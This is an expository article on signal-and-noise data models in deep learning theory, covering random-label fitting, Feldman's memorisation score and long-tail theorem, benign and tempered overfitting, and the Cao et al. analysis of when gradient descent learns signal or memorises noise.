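# Learning common features and memorising atypical examples: signal-and-noise data models of neural network training

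## What does it mean for a network to memorise an example, and why study it with synthetic data?

Signal-and-noise data models are artificial datasets that theorists use to study how neural networks learn. Each example combines a pattern shared by its whole class, the *signal*, with detail unique to that example, the *input noise*. Because theorists specify how the data is generated, they can prove when training makes a network learn the shared pattern, when it makes the network memorise single examples, and whether the memorising does any damage. They use these models to study a puzzle about ordinary networks trained on ordinary photographs.

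A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called *parameters* or weights, which engineers set by training the network on examples with known answers, called labels. Training starts from random weights and uses a number called the loss to measure how far the network's outputs are from the labels. *Gradient descent* calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this many times.

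*Training error* is the share of training examples that the finished network gets wrong. *Test error* is the share it gets wrong among fresh examples from the same source. The difference between the two is the *generalisation gap*. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Random guessing gets about 10% of the images right.

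A network is *overparameterised* when it has enough parameters to fit the training labels even if they were chosen at random. It *interpolates* when it fits every training label. In classical statistics, both are warning signs. The classical guarantees of a small generalisation gap require a restricted class of functions. On this view, a model flexible enough to fit anything will *overfit*, meaning it will fit accidental patterns in the training set and predict badly on new data.

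### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one, which left no pattern linking images to labels. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 weights, still reached 100% accuracy on the training images with the same training settings. It scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images but scored 85.75% on the test images.

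Both runs left out the usual *regularisers*, the penalties and image distortions that engineers add to discourage overfitting. Adding two of them raised test accuracy with true labels to 89.05%, so they help a little but cannot be the main reason the network generalises. On ImageNet, with well over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. The team also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, in varying proportions. The networks fitted the training set perfectly every time, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. The networks were evidently learning whatever real pattern remained and memorising the rest.

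Even a small network can do this. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction places all the inputs along a single line and gives each its own hidden unit, which switches on just before that input's position. Each unit can then correct the output for its own input without changing the output for earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 2,352 numbers, this comes to 102,352 weights, about 6% of the number in the small Inception network.

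The two runs shared the same images, network and training procedure, which is a problem for the classical account. An explanation of the 85.75% that mentions only the size of the network or the training procedure would have to predict the same success on random labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why it doesn't help to reply that gradient descent reaches only a small and simple part of what the network could represent. If the reachable functions were so limited, training error on the random labels would have been high, and it was not.

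Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, does not find this mysterious. He points out that a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, reproduces the CIFAR-10 result, and that decades-old bounds apply to it. These bounds depend on the particular function that training found. If that function fits the training data and also compresses to a small file, its test error is probably low. This seems right, but the bound is tight only when a preference for compressible functions happens to suit the data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling a function simple does not explain why it predicts well. On either view, the explanation has to involve the data, since Zhang and colleagues changed only the labels.

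### A score for memorisation

A network that fits an example has not necessarily memorised it. It might have got the label right anyway, from what it learned elsewhere. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a definition. Take a training procedure A, a dataset S, and the i-th example in it, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. The amount of *label memorisation* is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[network trained on S outputs yᵢ for xᵢ] − Pr[network trained on S without example i outputs yᵢ for xᵢ].

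The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights.

Suppose the dataset contains a photograph of a cat half buried in a laundry basket, labelled "cat". An engineer trains 100 networks on the full dataset, and 95 label the photograph correctly. The engineer then deletes the photograph and trains 100 more networks, and only 20 label it correctly. The score is the difference between the two rates, 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5, so this label counts as memorised. For a cat sitting in plain view, the two rates might be 0.99 and 0.97. The networks fit that photograph just as well, but they can learn its label from the other cats in the dataset, so the score is only 0.02.

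The average score over the training set equals the generalisation gap, in expectation over the choice of dataset. For the small Inception network trained on random labels, the gap was 100% minus 9.78%, so the average score was about 0.90. The network had to memorise every label, but the score is below 1 because a network that had not seen an example would still guess its label correctly one time in ten. With true labels the gap was about 14 points, which suggests an average score near 0.14, so even a network that generalises well memorises something.

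The score depends on the rest of the dataset as much as on the example. If a second copy of the laundry-basket photograph is added to the training set, the score of each copy drops to almost nothing, because deleting one leaves the other in the set. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate that measuring the score directly for 50,000 examples, to within a standard deviation of 0.1, would take millions of training runs. They instead used a few thousand runs, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained on a given example with those trained without it.

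In work on language models, "memorisation" usually refers instead to a model's ability to reproduce stretches of its training text. The with-and-without comparison is also used there. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Ho, Lemley and Liang (2026) argue that reproducing a passage is evidence of memorisation only when the model gives it a higher probability than comparable passages that were not in the training data. Label memorisation concerns only the answer attached to an input, and a network can memorise that answer without being able to reproduce the input.

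### Three things that go by the name of noise

High memorisation scores turn up for quite different reasons, and the literature often uses "noise" or "outlier" for all of them.

*Label noise* means wrong labels, such as "donkey" on a photograph of a horse. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets of ten popular benchmarks. Theorists usually model label noise by flipping each label with a fixed probability.

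*Input noise* is detail specific to one example, such as the exact arrangement of leaves behind a bird or the grain of the camera sensor. Every photograph has it, including typical ones with correct labels. In the simplest models it carries no information about the label, but it identifies the example, so a network can use it to store a label, right or wrong. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) calls this part of an artificial input a "barcode".

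An *atypical example*, such as the cat in the laundry basket, has a correct label but shares little with the rest of its class. Feldman distinguishes atypical examples from outliers by how common their kind is. If a kind of cat photograph makes up about 1/n of the data, where n is the size of the training set, more of them will probably turn up later, and memorising one could help classify them. An outlier belongs to a kind so rare that memorising it has no significant benefit. Feldman's argument starts from the fact that a learner can't tell the two apart from a single example, so it may need to memorise both.

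Mislabelled and atypical examples call for opposite treatment. More photographs of cats in baskets would help a network classify the next one, but more photographs of horses won't make "donkey" the right label for a horse. Yet a network can treat the two kinds of example much alike during training. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, built training sets from CIFAR images in which 20% of the examples had shuffled labels, 20% were atypical and the rest were typical. They then tracked the probability that the network gave to each example's label. In plain training, the mislabelled and atypical groups overlapped more and more, and by the end this probability could not separate them. When the team added randomly flipped and cropped versions of the images, the network gave higher probabilities to the labels of the atypical group than to those of the mislabelled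 group. The team had to create the mislabelled examples themselves because ordinary datasets don't identify their errors. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, criticise current frameworks for still failing to distinguish atypical data from erroneous data. Feldman's score does not separate them either, since Feldman and Zhang found atypical, outlying and mislabelled images mixed together among the highest scores.

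### Benign and harmful overfitting

Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, in both the training and test data. The best possible test error is then 10%, because nobody can predict a random flip. An interpolating network has zero training error, so it has fitted every wrong label in the training data. Theorists call this *benign overfitting* if the test error still comes close to 10%, and *harmful* overfitting if it stays a constant amount above that. Sterkenburg and colleagues reasonably prefer the term "benign interpolation", because "overfitting" already implies bad predictions.

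Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, divide harmful overfitting into two kinds. Overfitting is catastrophic if the classifier ends up no better than guessing as the training set grows, and tempered if it settles somewhere between guessing and the best possible. They flipped some of the labels on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then trained a large image network until it fit every training label. The overfitting was tempered, because the extra error did not go away with more data. So "benign" fits many of the theorems better than it fits this kind of network. Part of the reason is that, as *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) observes, almost all the results on benign overfitting in neural networks assume inputs with far more dimensions than there are training examples.

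Learners that memorise the same amount can suffer different amounts of harm, as Nikolaou (2026) shows in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*. Each input has one informative number and 16 irrelevant coin flips, and the labels are wrong 15% of the time. Nikolaou ran five learning methods on 4,096 examples. All five had a training error of about 0.001, but their test errors exceeded the best possible by between 0.001 and 0.131. A fully grown decision tree did worst, and a purpose-built method that keeps the training set as a look-up table did best. This method returns the stored label, even if it is wrong, for an input it has seen, and otherwise takes a majority vote among training examples with the same informative number. Nikolaou proves that every interpolating method stores the same amount of label noise. The methods differ in how much of that noise affects their predictions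 on new inputs.

### Data with a known recipe

That leakage is hard to trace in a real network trained on real photographs, because nobody can say which part of a photograph is the class pattern and which part is incidental. In a synthetic model, we know which part is which because we generate the images ourselves. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analyses the basic version, which treats an image as two patches, each a list of numbers. A coin toss decides the label, plus or minus. One patch carries a fixed pattern, with its sign reversed for the minus class. The other carries random numbers, drawn afresh for every image and independent of the label.

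A network can fit such data in two ways. It can use the pattern, in which case it also classifies new images correctly. Or, if a patch holds more numbers than there are training images, it can associate each training image's label with that image's random patch. This also gives perfect training accuracy, but accuracy on new images is no better than chance. Which solution gradient descent reaches depends heavily on the *signal-to-noise ratio*, the length of the signal vector divided by the typical length of the noise vector.

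Synthetic data lets theorists track learning and memorisation separately. In this model every step of gradient descent changes the weights only along the signal and along the noise patches of the training images, so Cao and colleagues can split the trained weights exactly into those parts. Growth along the noise patches is *noise memorisation*. It is measured from the weights, whereas Feldman's score depends on what happens on retraining. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) reports a simulation with a weak signal in which standard gradient descent brought the training loss close to zero, but noise memorisation had far outgrown signal learning and the network did badly on test data. The training loss alone would not have revealed the problem. The theorist can also vary the signal strength while holding everything else fixed, and knows the best possible test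 error exactly, neither of which is possible with a collection of photographs.

Synthetic data also has drawbacks. Photographs do not divide into a patch that matters and a patch that does not, and whether a detail counts as signal depends on the task. For example, the texture of an animal's coat is incidental when telling animals from ships but essential when telling breeds apart. The two-patch recipe also makes memorised detail useless on new images by design, because the random patch has nothing to do with the label. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this conflicts with experiments in which memorisation improved generalisation, especially on data with many rare kinds of example. The basic recipe contains no rare kinds, since every image of a class carries the same pattern at the same strength.

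## Why might a learner need to memorise rare examples?

Feldman built a model in which remembering individual examples helps a good deal, unlike in the two-patch recipe, where a network that has learned the class pattern gains nothing by it. In Feldman's model, the data comes in many kinds, most of them rare, and knowing the labels of some kinds helps little in guessing the labels of others. Feldman proved that under these conditions, any learning algorithm that fails to fit the examples that appear only once in its training data will make more mistakes on new data than necessary.

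### A population of kinds

Suppose there are N kinds of example, each with one correct label and a frequency, which is its share of the population. In the simplest version, all examples of a kind are identical, so "cat half buried in a laundry basket" is a single input that may appear several times. The training set consists of n independent draws from the population, and test examples come from the same population.

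The learner doesn't know the labels or the frequencies, but it may know roughly what frequencies to expect. Feldman represents this knowledge as a list of possible values, called the *prior*. Each kind gets a value picked independently at random from the list, and the values are then rescaled to add up to 1. So the learner might know that a few kinds are common and thousands are very rare, but not which ones.

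A separate random draw fixes the labels. They can follow patterns, such as similar kinds tending to share a label, that let the learner guess some labels in advance. The theorem matters most when the learner cannot guess them, either because they are too irregular or because finding the rule behind them would take too much computation.

Feldman scores an algorithm by its expected test error, averaged over all these random choices. The best possible algorithm is a look-up table that stores the label of every kind in the training set and gives the most probable label for every other kind. It makes errors only on those other kinds, and it doesn't need the prior.

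### The price of an unfitted singleton

A *singleton* is a training example that is the only one of its kind in the training set. For singletons, Feldman's theorem states that every algorithm A satisfies

expected error of A ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that A gets wrong),

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, and E is the average over the possible frequencies. τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. For a kind of frequency α to appear exactly once, one of the n draws must produce it and the other n − 1 must not, which happens with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. Bayes' rule weights each possible frequency by this probability. Averaging α with those weights gives the formula, since the factor n cancels.

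The proof follows from this reading. An algorithm that gets a singleton's label wrong will also be wrong on every test example of that kind, and these examples make up a share τ₁ of the test data on average. Knowing the labels does not improve this estimate, because the data model draws them independently of the frequencies. Adding up this error over all the singletons the algorithm gets wrong gives the bound. The full theorem has similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on in the training data.

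Strictly, this theorem is about fitting. Fitting an example requires memorising it when the learner cannot predict its label from the rest of the data. With ten equally likely labels, a learner that fits such a singleton has a memorisation score of 0.9 on it, the same as for the random labels on CIFAR-10.

Most of the test error from failing to memorise singletons comes from kinds with a frequency near 1/n. A kind with frequency 1/n has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, and getting it wrong adds 1/n to the test error. A kind twenty times as common will almost never be a singleton (the chance is about one in 24 million). Kinds with frequency 1/n² can produce many singletons, but each kind makes up only 1/n² of the test data. Feldman proves that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the share of the data in kinds with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. But if the prior has a wide enough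 gap around 1/n, and every kind below the gap has a frequency of at most 1/(2n²), then ignoring all the singletons adds at most 1/n to the test error in total. In that case, a learner gains little from memorising singletons, even if the dataset contains many of them.

### The calculation for a Zipf distribution

In a Zipf distribution, the standard example of a long tail, the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 kinds and n = 50,000 training examples. The most common kind then makes up nearly 9% of the data, the kind ranked about 4,400th has a frequency of 1/n, and the rarest has a frequency of about 0.09/n.

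About 17% of the training examples, or roughly 8,500, are singletons. τ₁ is about 0.47/n, so getting one singleton wrong adds about one error per 100,000 test examples. An algorithm that gets all 0.17n singletons wrong therefore has an extra error of 0.17n × 0.47/n ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points. An algorithm that has only failed to memorise them will guess, and with ten equally common classes it will guess right one time in ten, which reduces the extra error to 0.9 × 8, or about 7 points.

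The best possible error in this example is about 15%. The Good–Turing estimate, a classical rule of thumb, uses the share of singletons in a sample to estimate the share of new data that will belong to kinds the sample missed (*Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing*, 2015). About 17% of test examples are therefore of unseen kinds, and even the best algorithm gets nine tenths of those wrong, which gives the 15%. An algorithm that memorises no singletons has an error of about 22%. With two classes, guessing works better, and Feldman's figures fall to a best possible error of 8.5%, plus 4 points if the algorithm memorises no singletons.

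How much a limit on memorisation lowers accuracy depends on the number of kinds relative to the number of examples. Feldman shows this with an algorithm whose memorisation score cannot exceed 0.5, so with ten classes it gets a singleton right at most 60% of the time. With 5,000 kinds, the limit lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points if there are 50,000 examples and by 3.5 points if there are only 10,000. If one dataset contains both populations, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy from the same limit. This matters in practice because some privacy techniques limit how much any single example can change the model.

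However, nobody can count the kinds in a real dataset, because the relevant kinds are groups of examples that the learning algorithm treats as similar, and these need not match any category that a person would name. Feldman does point to collections of photographs in which the counts of objects and viewpoints recorded by human annotators have long tails. The 7 points are best read as evidence that the effect can be large, not as an estimate for any particular dataset.

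### Why the learner cannot skip the outliers

A learner cannot always save memory by memorising only the singletons that will be useful later. In Feldman's example, half the data belongs to n/2 kinds, each with frequency 1/n, and the other half to n²/2 kinds, each with frequency 1/n². In a large sample, about 27% of the singletons come from the more common kinds and are worth remembering, while the rest come from kinds that will almost certainly never appear again.

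A learner that knew the frequencies could ignore the second group and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. A learner that knows only the prior has to treat the two groups alike, because every example in both has occurred once and the labels carry no information about frequency. If there are two classes and it guesses on all the singletons, its test error is about 9 percentage points higher than it needs to be. It should therefore memorise all of them, even though nearly three quarters of the stored labels will never be useful.

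The example also shows why relying on the classical guarantees leads to bad decisions here. A bound on test error that does not depend on the prior has to hold even if every singleton is a useless outlier, so an engineer who used it to decide how many labels to memorise would memorise no singletons.

This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that a learner cannot tell from an example how common its kind is. This is doubtful for photographs, since a corrupted scan is often visibly corrupted. The second is that memorising an outlier does no harm. This is true of a look-up table, where storing one more label leaves all the other answers unchanged, but a network stores everything in the same weights, so memorising one example may change its answers to others. Li and colleagues consider it unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets.

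*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument from labels to whole examples. In one of its tasks, each example is a string of d bits. Examples of the same kind share a few fixed bits, and the rest are random. A learner that has seen only one example of a kind can't tell which bits are fixed, so it has to keep nearly all of them. The paper proves that any algorithm close to the best possible accuracy must store a constant fraction of all the nd bits in a training set of n examples, even though most of those bits are irrelevant to the task. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, including neural networks, on such data and tried to reconstruct training examples using only the classifiers' answers to queries. When an example was the only one of its kind in the training set, they recovered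 over 97% of its bits on average.

The need to memorise depends on the amount of data. Brown and colleagues note that if N kinds of example are equally common, a sample of about N log N examples will probably contain no kind that appears only once.

### When the label may be wrong

The same reasoning covers some mislabelled examples. If a singleton's label might be wrong but is still more likely to be right than any other label, the learner does best to fit it. Feldman proves that not fitting it increases the expected error by τ₁ multiplied by a confidence margin, which is the probability that the given label is correct minus the probability that the most likely alternative is correct.

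Suppose an annotator replaces 20% of labels with a class picked at random from all ten, including the correct one. Each label is then correct with probability 0.82, and each alternative has probability 0.02, so the margin is 0.8. In the Zipf example, the average error added by leaving a singleton unfitted falls from 0.47/n to about 0.38/n. The learner should still fit every singleton, including those with wrong labels, because it cannot tell which ones they are.

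With noisy labels, Feldman's argument supports memorising singletons but not interpolating the whole training set. When an example belongs to a common kind, the learner can rely on the others like it. If the training set has 200 near-identical photographs of horses and one is labelled "donkey", the other 199 labels are better evidence for how to classify similar photographs. Fitting the "donkey" label is unnecessary and may do harm. The networks described earlier fitted every corrupted label, which is more than the theorem requires.

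### From identical copies to photographs

Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so the argument fails as it stands. Feldman observes that one could change any classifier's answers on the exact training images and leave all its other answers the same. This could raise its training error from 0% to 100% with practically no change in test error.

To rule this out, Feldman assumes *coupling*, which means that an algorithm's prediction on a training example resembles its predictions on other examples of the same kind. If x is the only training example of its kind, the label that the trained model gives to x and the label it gives to a fresh random example of that kind must have similar distributions. These distributions may differ by at most 1 − λ₁ in *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to any set of labels. If λ₁ = 1 the two distributions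 are the same, and if λ₁ = 0 they may be entirely different. The error added by a wrong singleton becomes λ₁τ₁ instead of τ₁, so with λ₁ = 0.5 the 7 points of the Zipf example shrink to about 3.5. The theorem also assumes that kinds do not overlap and that all examples of a kind share a label.

Coupling is easy to check for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example. If every example lies closer to all members of its own kind than to any other kind, one training example determines the label given to the whole kind, and λ₁ = 1. Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers that keep a wide margin between classes, if examples of the same kind point in similar directions and different kinds point in nearly unrelated ones. In a simple case with randomly placed kinds, this condition holds when inputs have on the order of n² dimensions, where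 n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples, that means billions of numbers per input, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has about three thousand. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so coupling may well hold in far fewer dimensions. Feldman expects coupling in neural networks because their last layers behave somewhat like both kinds of classifier, but does not prove it.

### A linear classifier with an error floor

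*Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev et al., 2023) gives a continuous example that is simple enough to draw. It scores each film review by the number of positive phrases minus the number of negative ones. Positive reviews score above zero, and most negative reviews score below it. A few negative reviews use many positive phrases before turning the praise into an insult, and in the simplified model these score higher than the positive reviews.

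The model represents this as three clouds of points with the same spread. Positive examples form a cloud centred at a vector μ. A share p of the negative examples forms a cloud at −μ, and the remaining 1 − p forms one at 3μ. The two classes are equally common, so the rare group at 3μ makes up (1 − p)/2 of all the data.

Bolatov and colleagues compare two classical methods. Linear discriminant analysis fits one cloud to each class and separates the classes with a flat boundary. The clouds lie along a line in the order negative, positive, negative, so no flat boundary can separate both negative clouds from the positive one. The error therefore stays near or above (1 − p)/2, which is 5% when p = 0.9, however far apart the clouds are and however much data there is. Mixture discriminant analysis can fit two clouds to the negative class, and its error approaches zero as the clouds move apart and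 the data grows.

The result supports a weaker claim than Feldman's. In the standard simulation, with 7,000 training examples and p = 0.9, the rare group has about 350 members. Deleting any one of them would change almost nothing, so its memorisation score would be close to zero. The better classifier can represent a rare group, which is different from memorising individual labels. If the group were rare enough to supply only one example, the floor would be of order 1/n, and removing it would help very little. Feldman's loss is large because it adds up the losses from thousands of such groups.

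The better classifier also has exactly as many clouds as the data requires, so Bolatov and colleagues call this proper fitting, not benign overfitting. They did try classifiers with up to 71 clouds per class on 300 examples. These fitted the training set perfectly, and in a two-dimensional case with 30 clouds per class, the boundary stayed close to the best one. Pak, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2025) report in a follow-up, *Classifier Performance on Long-Tail Distributions*, that such over-specified classifiers also get below the simple classifier's limit.

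Bolatov and colleagues looked for the same gap in 6,920 sentences from real film reviews. They compared a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model with the same language model trained in full. The linear classifier made more errors, and the gap narrowed slightly as they removed the most strongly memorised training sentences. The direction of these results fits the theory, but full training also improves how the model represents ordinary sentences, so the gap doesn't isolate the benefit of memorising.

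### A bound on every algorithm

Feldman's theorem gives a lower bound on the extra error that results from leaving singletons unfitted. As Bolatov and colleagues point out, it does not guarantee that an algorithm that fits them will do well. A network could fit every singleton and still do badly on new data, for example because it wrongly applies a label memorised for one kind to another. Because the theorem covers every algorithm, it does not address whether gradient descent causes that sort of damage, or whether it learns the common kinds before it memorises the rare ones.

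The theorem also does not establish that networks memorise *because* their data has a long tail. Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels too, when memorising had no benefit. Feldman suggests that engineers keep the methods that score best on their benchmarks, and that on long-tailed data these are methods that memorise readily. This seems plausible, and if it is right, suppressing memorisation should reduce accuracy most where examples are scarce. Feldman and Zhang later tested the theory on image networks, and *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports lower accuracy on classes with few training photographs when a penalty stops the network memorising, with mixed effects on the other classes. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), Zhou, Ma and Ge analyse gradient descent directly,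 though only for a linear model, and prove that it can recover some features that appear in a single training example.

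## When does gradient descent learn the shared signal, and when does it memorise noise?

Cao and colleagues worked out when gradient descent learns the class pattern in the two-patch recipe and when it memorises the random patches instead. They tracked every weight of a small network from its random starting value until the training loss was close to zero. The outcome depends mainly on n × SNR^q, where n is the number of training examples and q is an exponent in the network's design. If this value is well above 1, the network learns the class pattern and does well on new images. If it is well below 1, the network fits the training set just as closely by memorising the random patches, but learns almost nothing about the classes.

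### The data and the network

In full, with each patch a vector of d numbers, the recipe for one example is:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose the label y, which is +1 or −1.
2. Draw a noise vector ξ from a Gaussian distribution that has standard deviation σₚ in every direction perpendicular to the signal vector μ, and no spread along μ.
3. Put yμ in one patch and ξ in the other.

The signal vector μ is the same for the whole dataset. When d is large, nearly all noise vectors have a length close to σₚ√d. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

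SNR = |μ| / (σₚ√d),

where |μ| is the length of μ. All the labels are correct and the signal patch determines them, so the best possible test error is zero.

The network is a two-layer convolutional network, which means that it applies the same weights to each part of the image. Each set of weights is a *filter*, a vector w with d entries. For each patch, the network computes the inner product ⟨w, patch⟩ by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The inner product is large and positive when the patch points in much the same direction as the filter, and zero when the two are perpendicular. The network then applies the activation function

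φ(z) = max(0, z)^q, with q greater than 2,

which turns negative inner products into zero and raises positive ones to the power q. Half of the filters are plus filters and half are minus filters, with m of each. The output is

f(x) = (1/m) × [sum of φ(⟨w, yμ⟩) + φ(⟨w, ξ⟩) over the plus filters] − (1/m) × [the same sum over the minus filters].

A positive output means "plus". Training changes only the filters. The second layer, which consists of the factors +1/m and −1/m, stays fixed.

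The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), which is close to zero when f(x) is large in magnitude and has the same sign as y. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the n training examples in steps of size η. The starting weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with a small standard deviation, σ₀.

### Splitting each filter into signal and noise

To find out how a training image moves a filter, differentiate φ(⟨w, patch⟩) with respect to w. The result is a number, φ′(⟨w, patch⟩), multiplied by the patch itself. An image can therefore move a filter in only two directions, along μ and along its own noise vector. After any number of steps, every filter has the form

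w = w₀ + jγ μ/|μ|² + Σᵢ ρᵢ ξᵢ/|ξᵢ|²,

where w₀ is the filter's starting value, ξᵢ is the noise vector of the i-th training image, and j is +1 for a plus filter and −1 for a minus filter. The number γ is the *signal coefficient*. Each ρᵢ is a *noise coefficient*, one for each training example. Every filter has its own γ and its own n noise coefficients, and all of them start at zero.

Dividing by the squared lengths makes the coefficients easy to interpret. For a plus filter, γ is exactly the amount by which the filter's inner product with μ has grown since the start of training. Each ρᵢ is only approximately the growth of the inner product with ξᵢ, because the noise vectors of different images are not quite perpendicular.

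The size of each push depends on how badly the network does on the image. Let

gᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(yᵢ f(xᵢ))),

which is the steepness of the loss on example i. It equals 1/2 when the output is zero and falls towards zero as the network becomes confident of the right label. One step of gradient descent then changes the coefficients as follows:

γ increases by (η/nm) × |μ|² × Σᵢ gᵢ φ′(⟨w, yᵢμ⟩).

ρᵢ increases by (η/nm) × |ξᵢ|² × gᵢ φ′(⟨w, ξᵢ⟩) if image i belongs to the filter's own class.

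ρᵢ decreases by the same amount if image i belongs to the other class.

The important difference is the sum over i in the rule for γ. All the training images contain the signal, and they all push γ upwards. This includes images of the opposite class. A minus image contains −μ, and training on it pushes a plus filter away from −μ, which is towards μ. A noise vector occurs in only one image, so only that image pushes its coefficient. (At any moment about half the images have no effect on a given filter's γ, because their inner products are negative and φ′ is zero there, but this changes the growth only by a constant factor.)

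Each term in these rules has a fixed sign, so the signal coefficient never decreases, and neither does the noise coefficient of an image in the filter's own class. For an image of the other class, ρᵢ decreases only until the filter's inner product with ξᵢ becomes negative, because φ′ is then zero. These negative coefficients therefore stay small. Cao and colleagues point out that earlier proofs tracked the inner products themselves, which can rise and fall during training because of other images' noise vectors. The coefficients are much easier to bound because each moves in only one direction.

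This split is now a standard tool. For example, *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) applies it to differentially private gradient descent, which adds randomness to each step to hide the influence of any single example.

### The first stage: growth from a small start

The update rules are still hard to solve because each gᵢ depends on the output and therefore on every coefficient of every filter. To handle this, Cao and colleagues divide training into two stages.

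In the first stage, the weights are so small that the output is close to zero for every image, and every gᵢ is close to 1/2. Treating the gᵢ as constants removes most of the interaction between coefficients. The rest comes from overlap between noise vectors, which is small in high dimension. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000, so memorising one image's noise hardly changes a filter's response to another's. With n images the small overlaps can add up, which is one reason the proof needs d to be far larger than n².

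The inner product of a plus filter with μ, written a, grows at each step by an amount proportional to |μ|² × a^(q−1). The factor a^(q−1) comes from φ′, and it means that a grows faster as it gets larger. With q = 3, a filter whose inner product is 0.02 grows four times as fast as one whose inner product is 0.01. The filter that happens to start closest to the direction of the signal therefore aligns with it first.

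For q = 3 and small steps, the solution is simple:

a(t) = a₀ / (1 − t/T),

where a₀ is the starting value and T is proportional to 1/(|μ|² a₀). Growth is very slow at first and then extremely fast. The inner product has only doubled after half the time T, and is ten times its starting value after 90% of it. The formula would give infinity at time T, but the first stage ends before that, when a reaches a constant size and the output is no longer close to zero. For general q, the time needed is proportional to 1/(|μ|² a₀^(q−2)).

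This feedback is missing from older theory on the *neural tangent kernel* regime. In that regime, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network's output is almost a linear function of them. In Cao and colleagues' analysis, the weights can move far from their starting values, and the network learns because its filters become more aligned with the signal.

The starting value a₀ also depends on the length of the signal. The inner product of a random filter with a fixed vector is proportional to the vector's length, so a₀ is roughly σ₀|μ|. Substituting this gives the time the signal coefficient needs to reach a constant size, leaving out constants and logarithms:

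signal time ≈ m / (η σ₀^(q−2)) × |μ|^(−q).

The calculation for the noise of one image is the same, with two changes. The vector now has length σₚ√d, and the push comes from one image out of n, so growth is n times slower:

noise time ≈ m / (η σ₀^(q−2)) × n × (σₚ√d)^(−q).

A longer vector has two advantages. Its squared length appears in the update rule, which accounts for two of the q powers of length. It also starts with a larger inner product, and the feedback loop amplifies that initial difference, which accounts for the other q − 2 powers.

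### The threshold

Dividing the two times cancels the shared factors:

noise time / signal time = n × (|μ| / (σₚ√d))^q = n × SNR^q.

If n × SNR^q is greater than 1, the signal coefficient reaches a constant size first, and if it is less than 1, the noise coefficients do. The boundary is at an SNR of about n^(−1/q).

Suppose that q = 3, there are 100 training images and the SNR is 0.5. In units where the signal has length 1, the noise vectors have length 2. Ignoring shared factors, the signal's inner product starts at 1, and its initial growth rate is its squared length (1) times its squared starting value (1), or 100% of its starting value per unit of time. The inner product with one image's noise starts at 2. Its initial growth rate is 4 × 4, divided by 100 because only one of the 100 images contributes to it, which gives 0.16, or 8% of its starting value. Relative to its starting value,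 the signal's inner product therefore grows 12.5 times as fast at first, which matches 100 × 0.5³. By the formula for a(t), the noise's inner product has risen by only about 9% when the signal's takes off.

If the SNR is reduced to 0.1, the noise vectors have length 10. The signal's growth is unchanged, but the noise's inner product starts at 10 and grows by 100 × 100 / 100 = 100, or ten times its starting value. Relative to their starting values, the noise now grows ten times as fast as the signal, which matches 100 × 0.1³ = 0.1. When the noise's inner product starts to grow sharply, the signal's has risen by about 11%.

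When q = 3, the critical SNR for 100 images is about 0.22. The noise vector is then about 4.6 times as long as the signal, and the network learns the two equally fast only because all 100 images share the signal. More data lowers the critical SNR slowly. Lowering it to 0.1 takes about 1,000 images, and each halving takes eight times as many.

### The second stage: fitting the training set

Once the faster coefficients reach a constant size, the outputs are no longer close to zero and the gᵢ begin to shrink. Training continues for a long time after this, but Cao and colleagues prove that the slower coefficients do not catch up.

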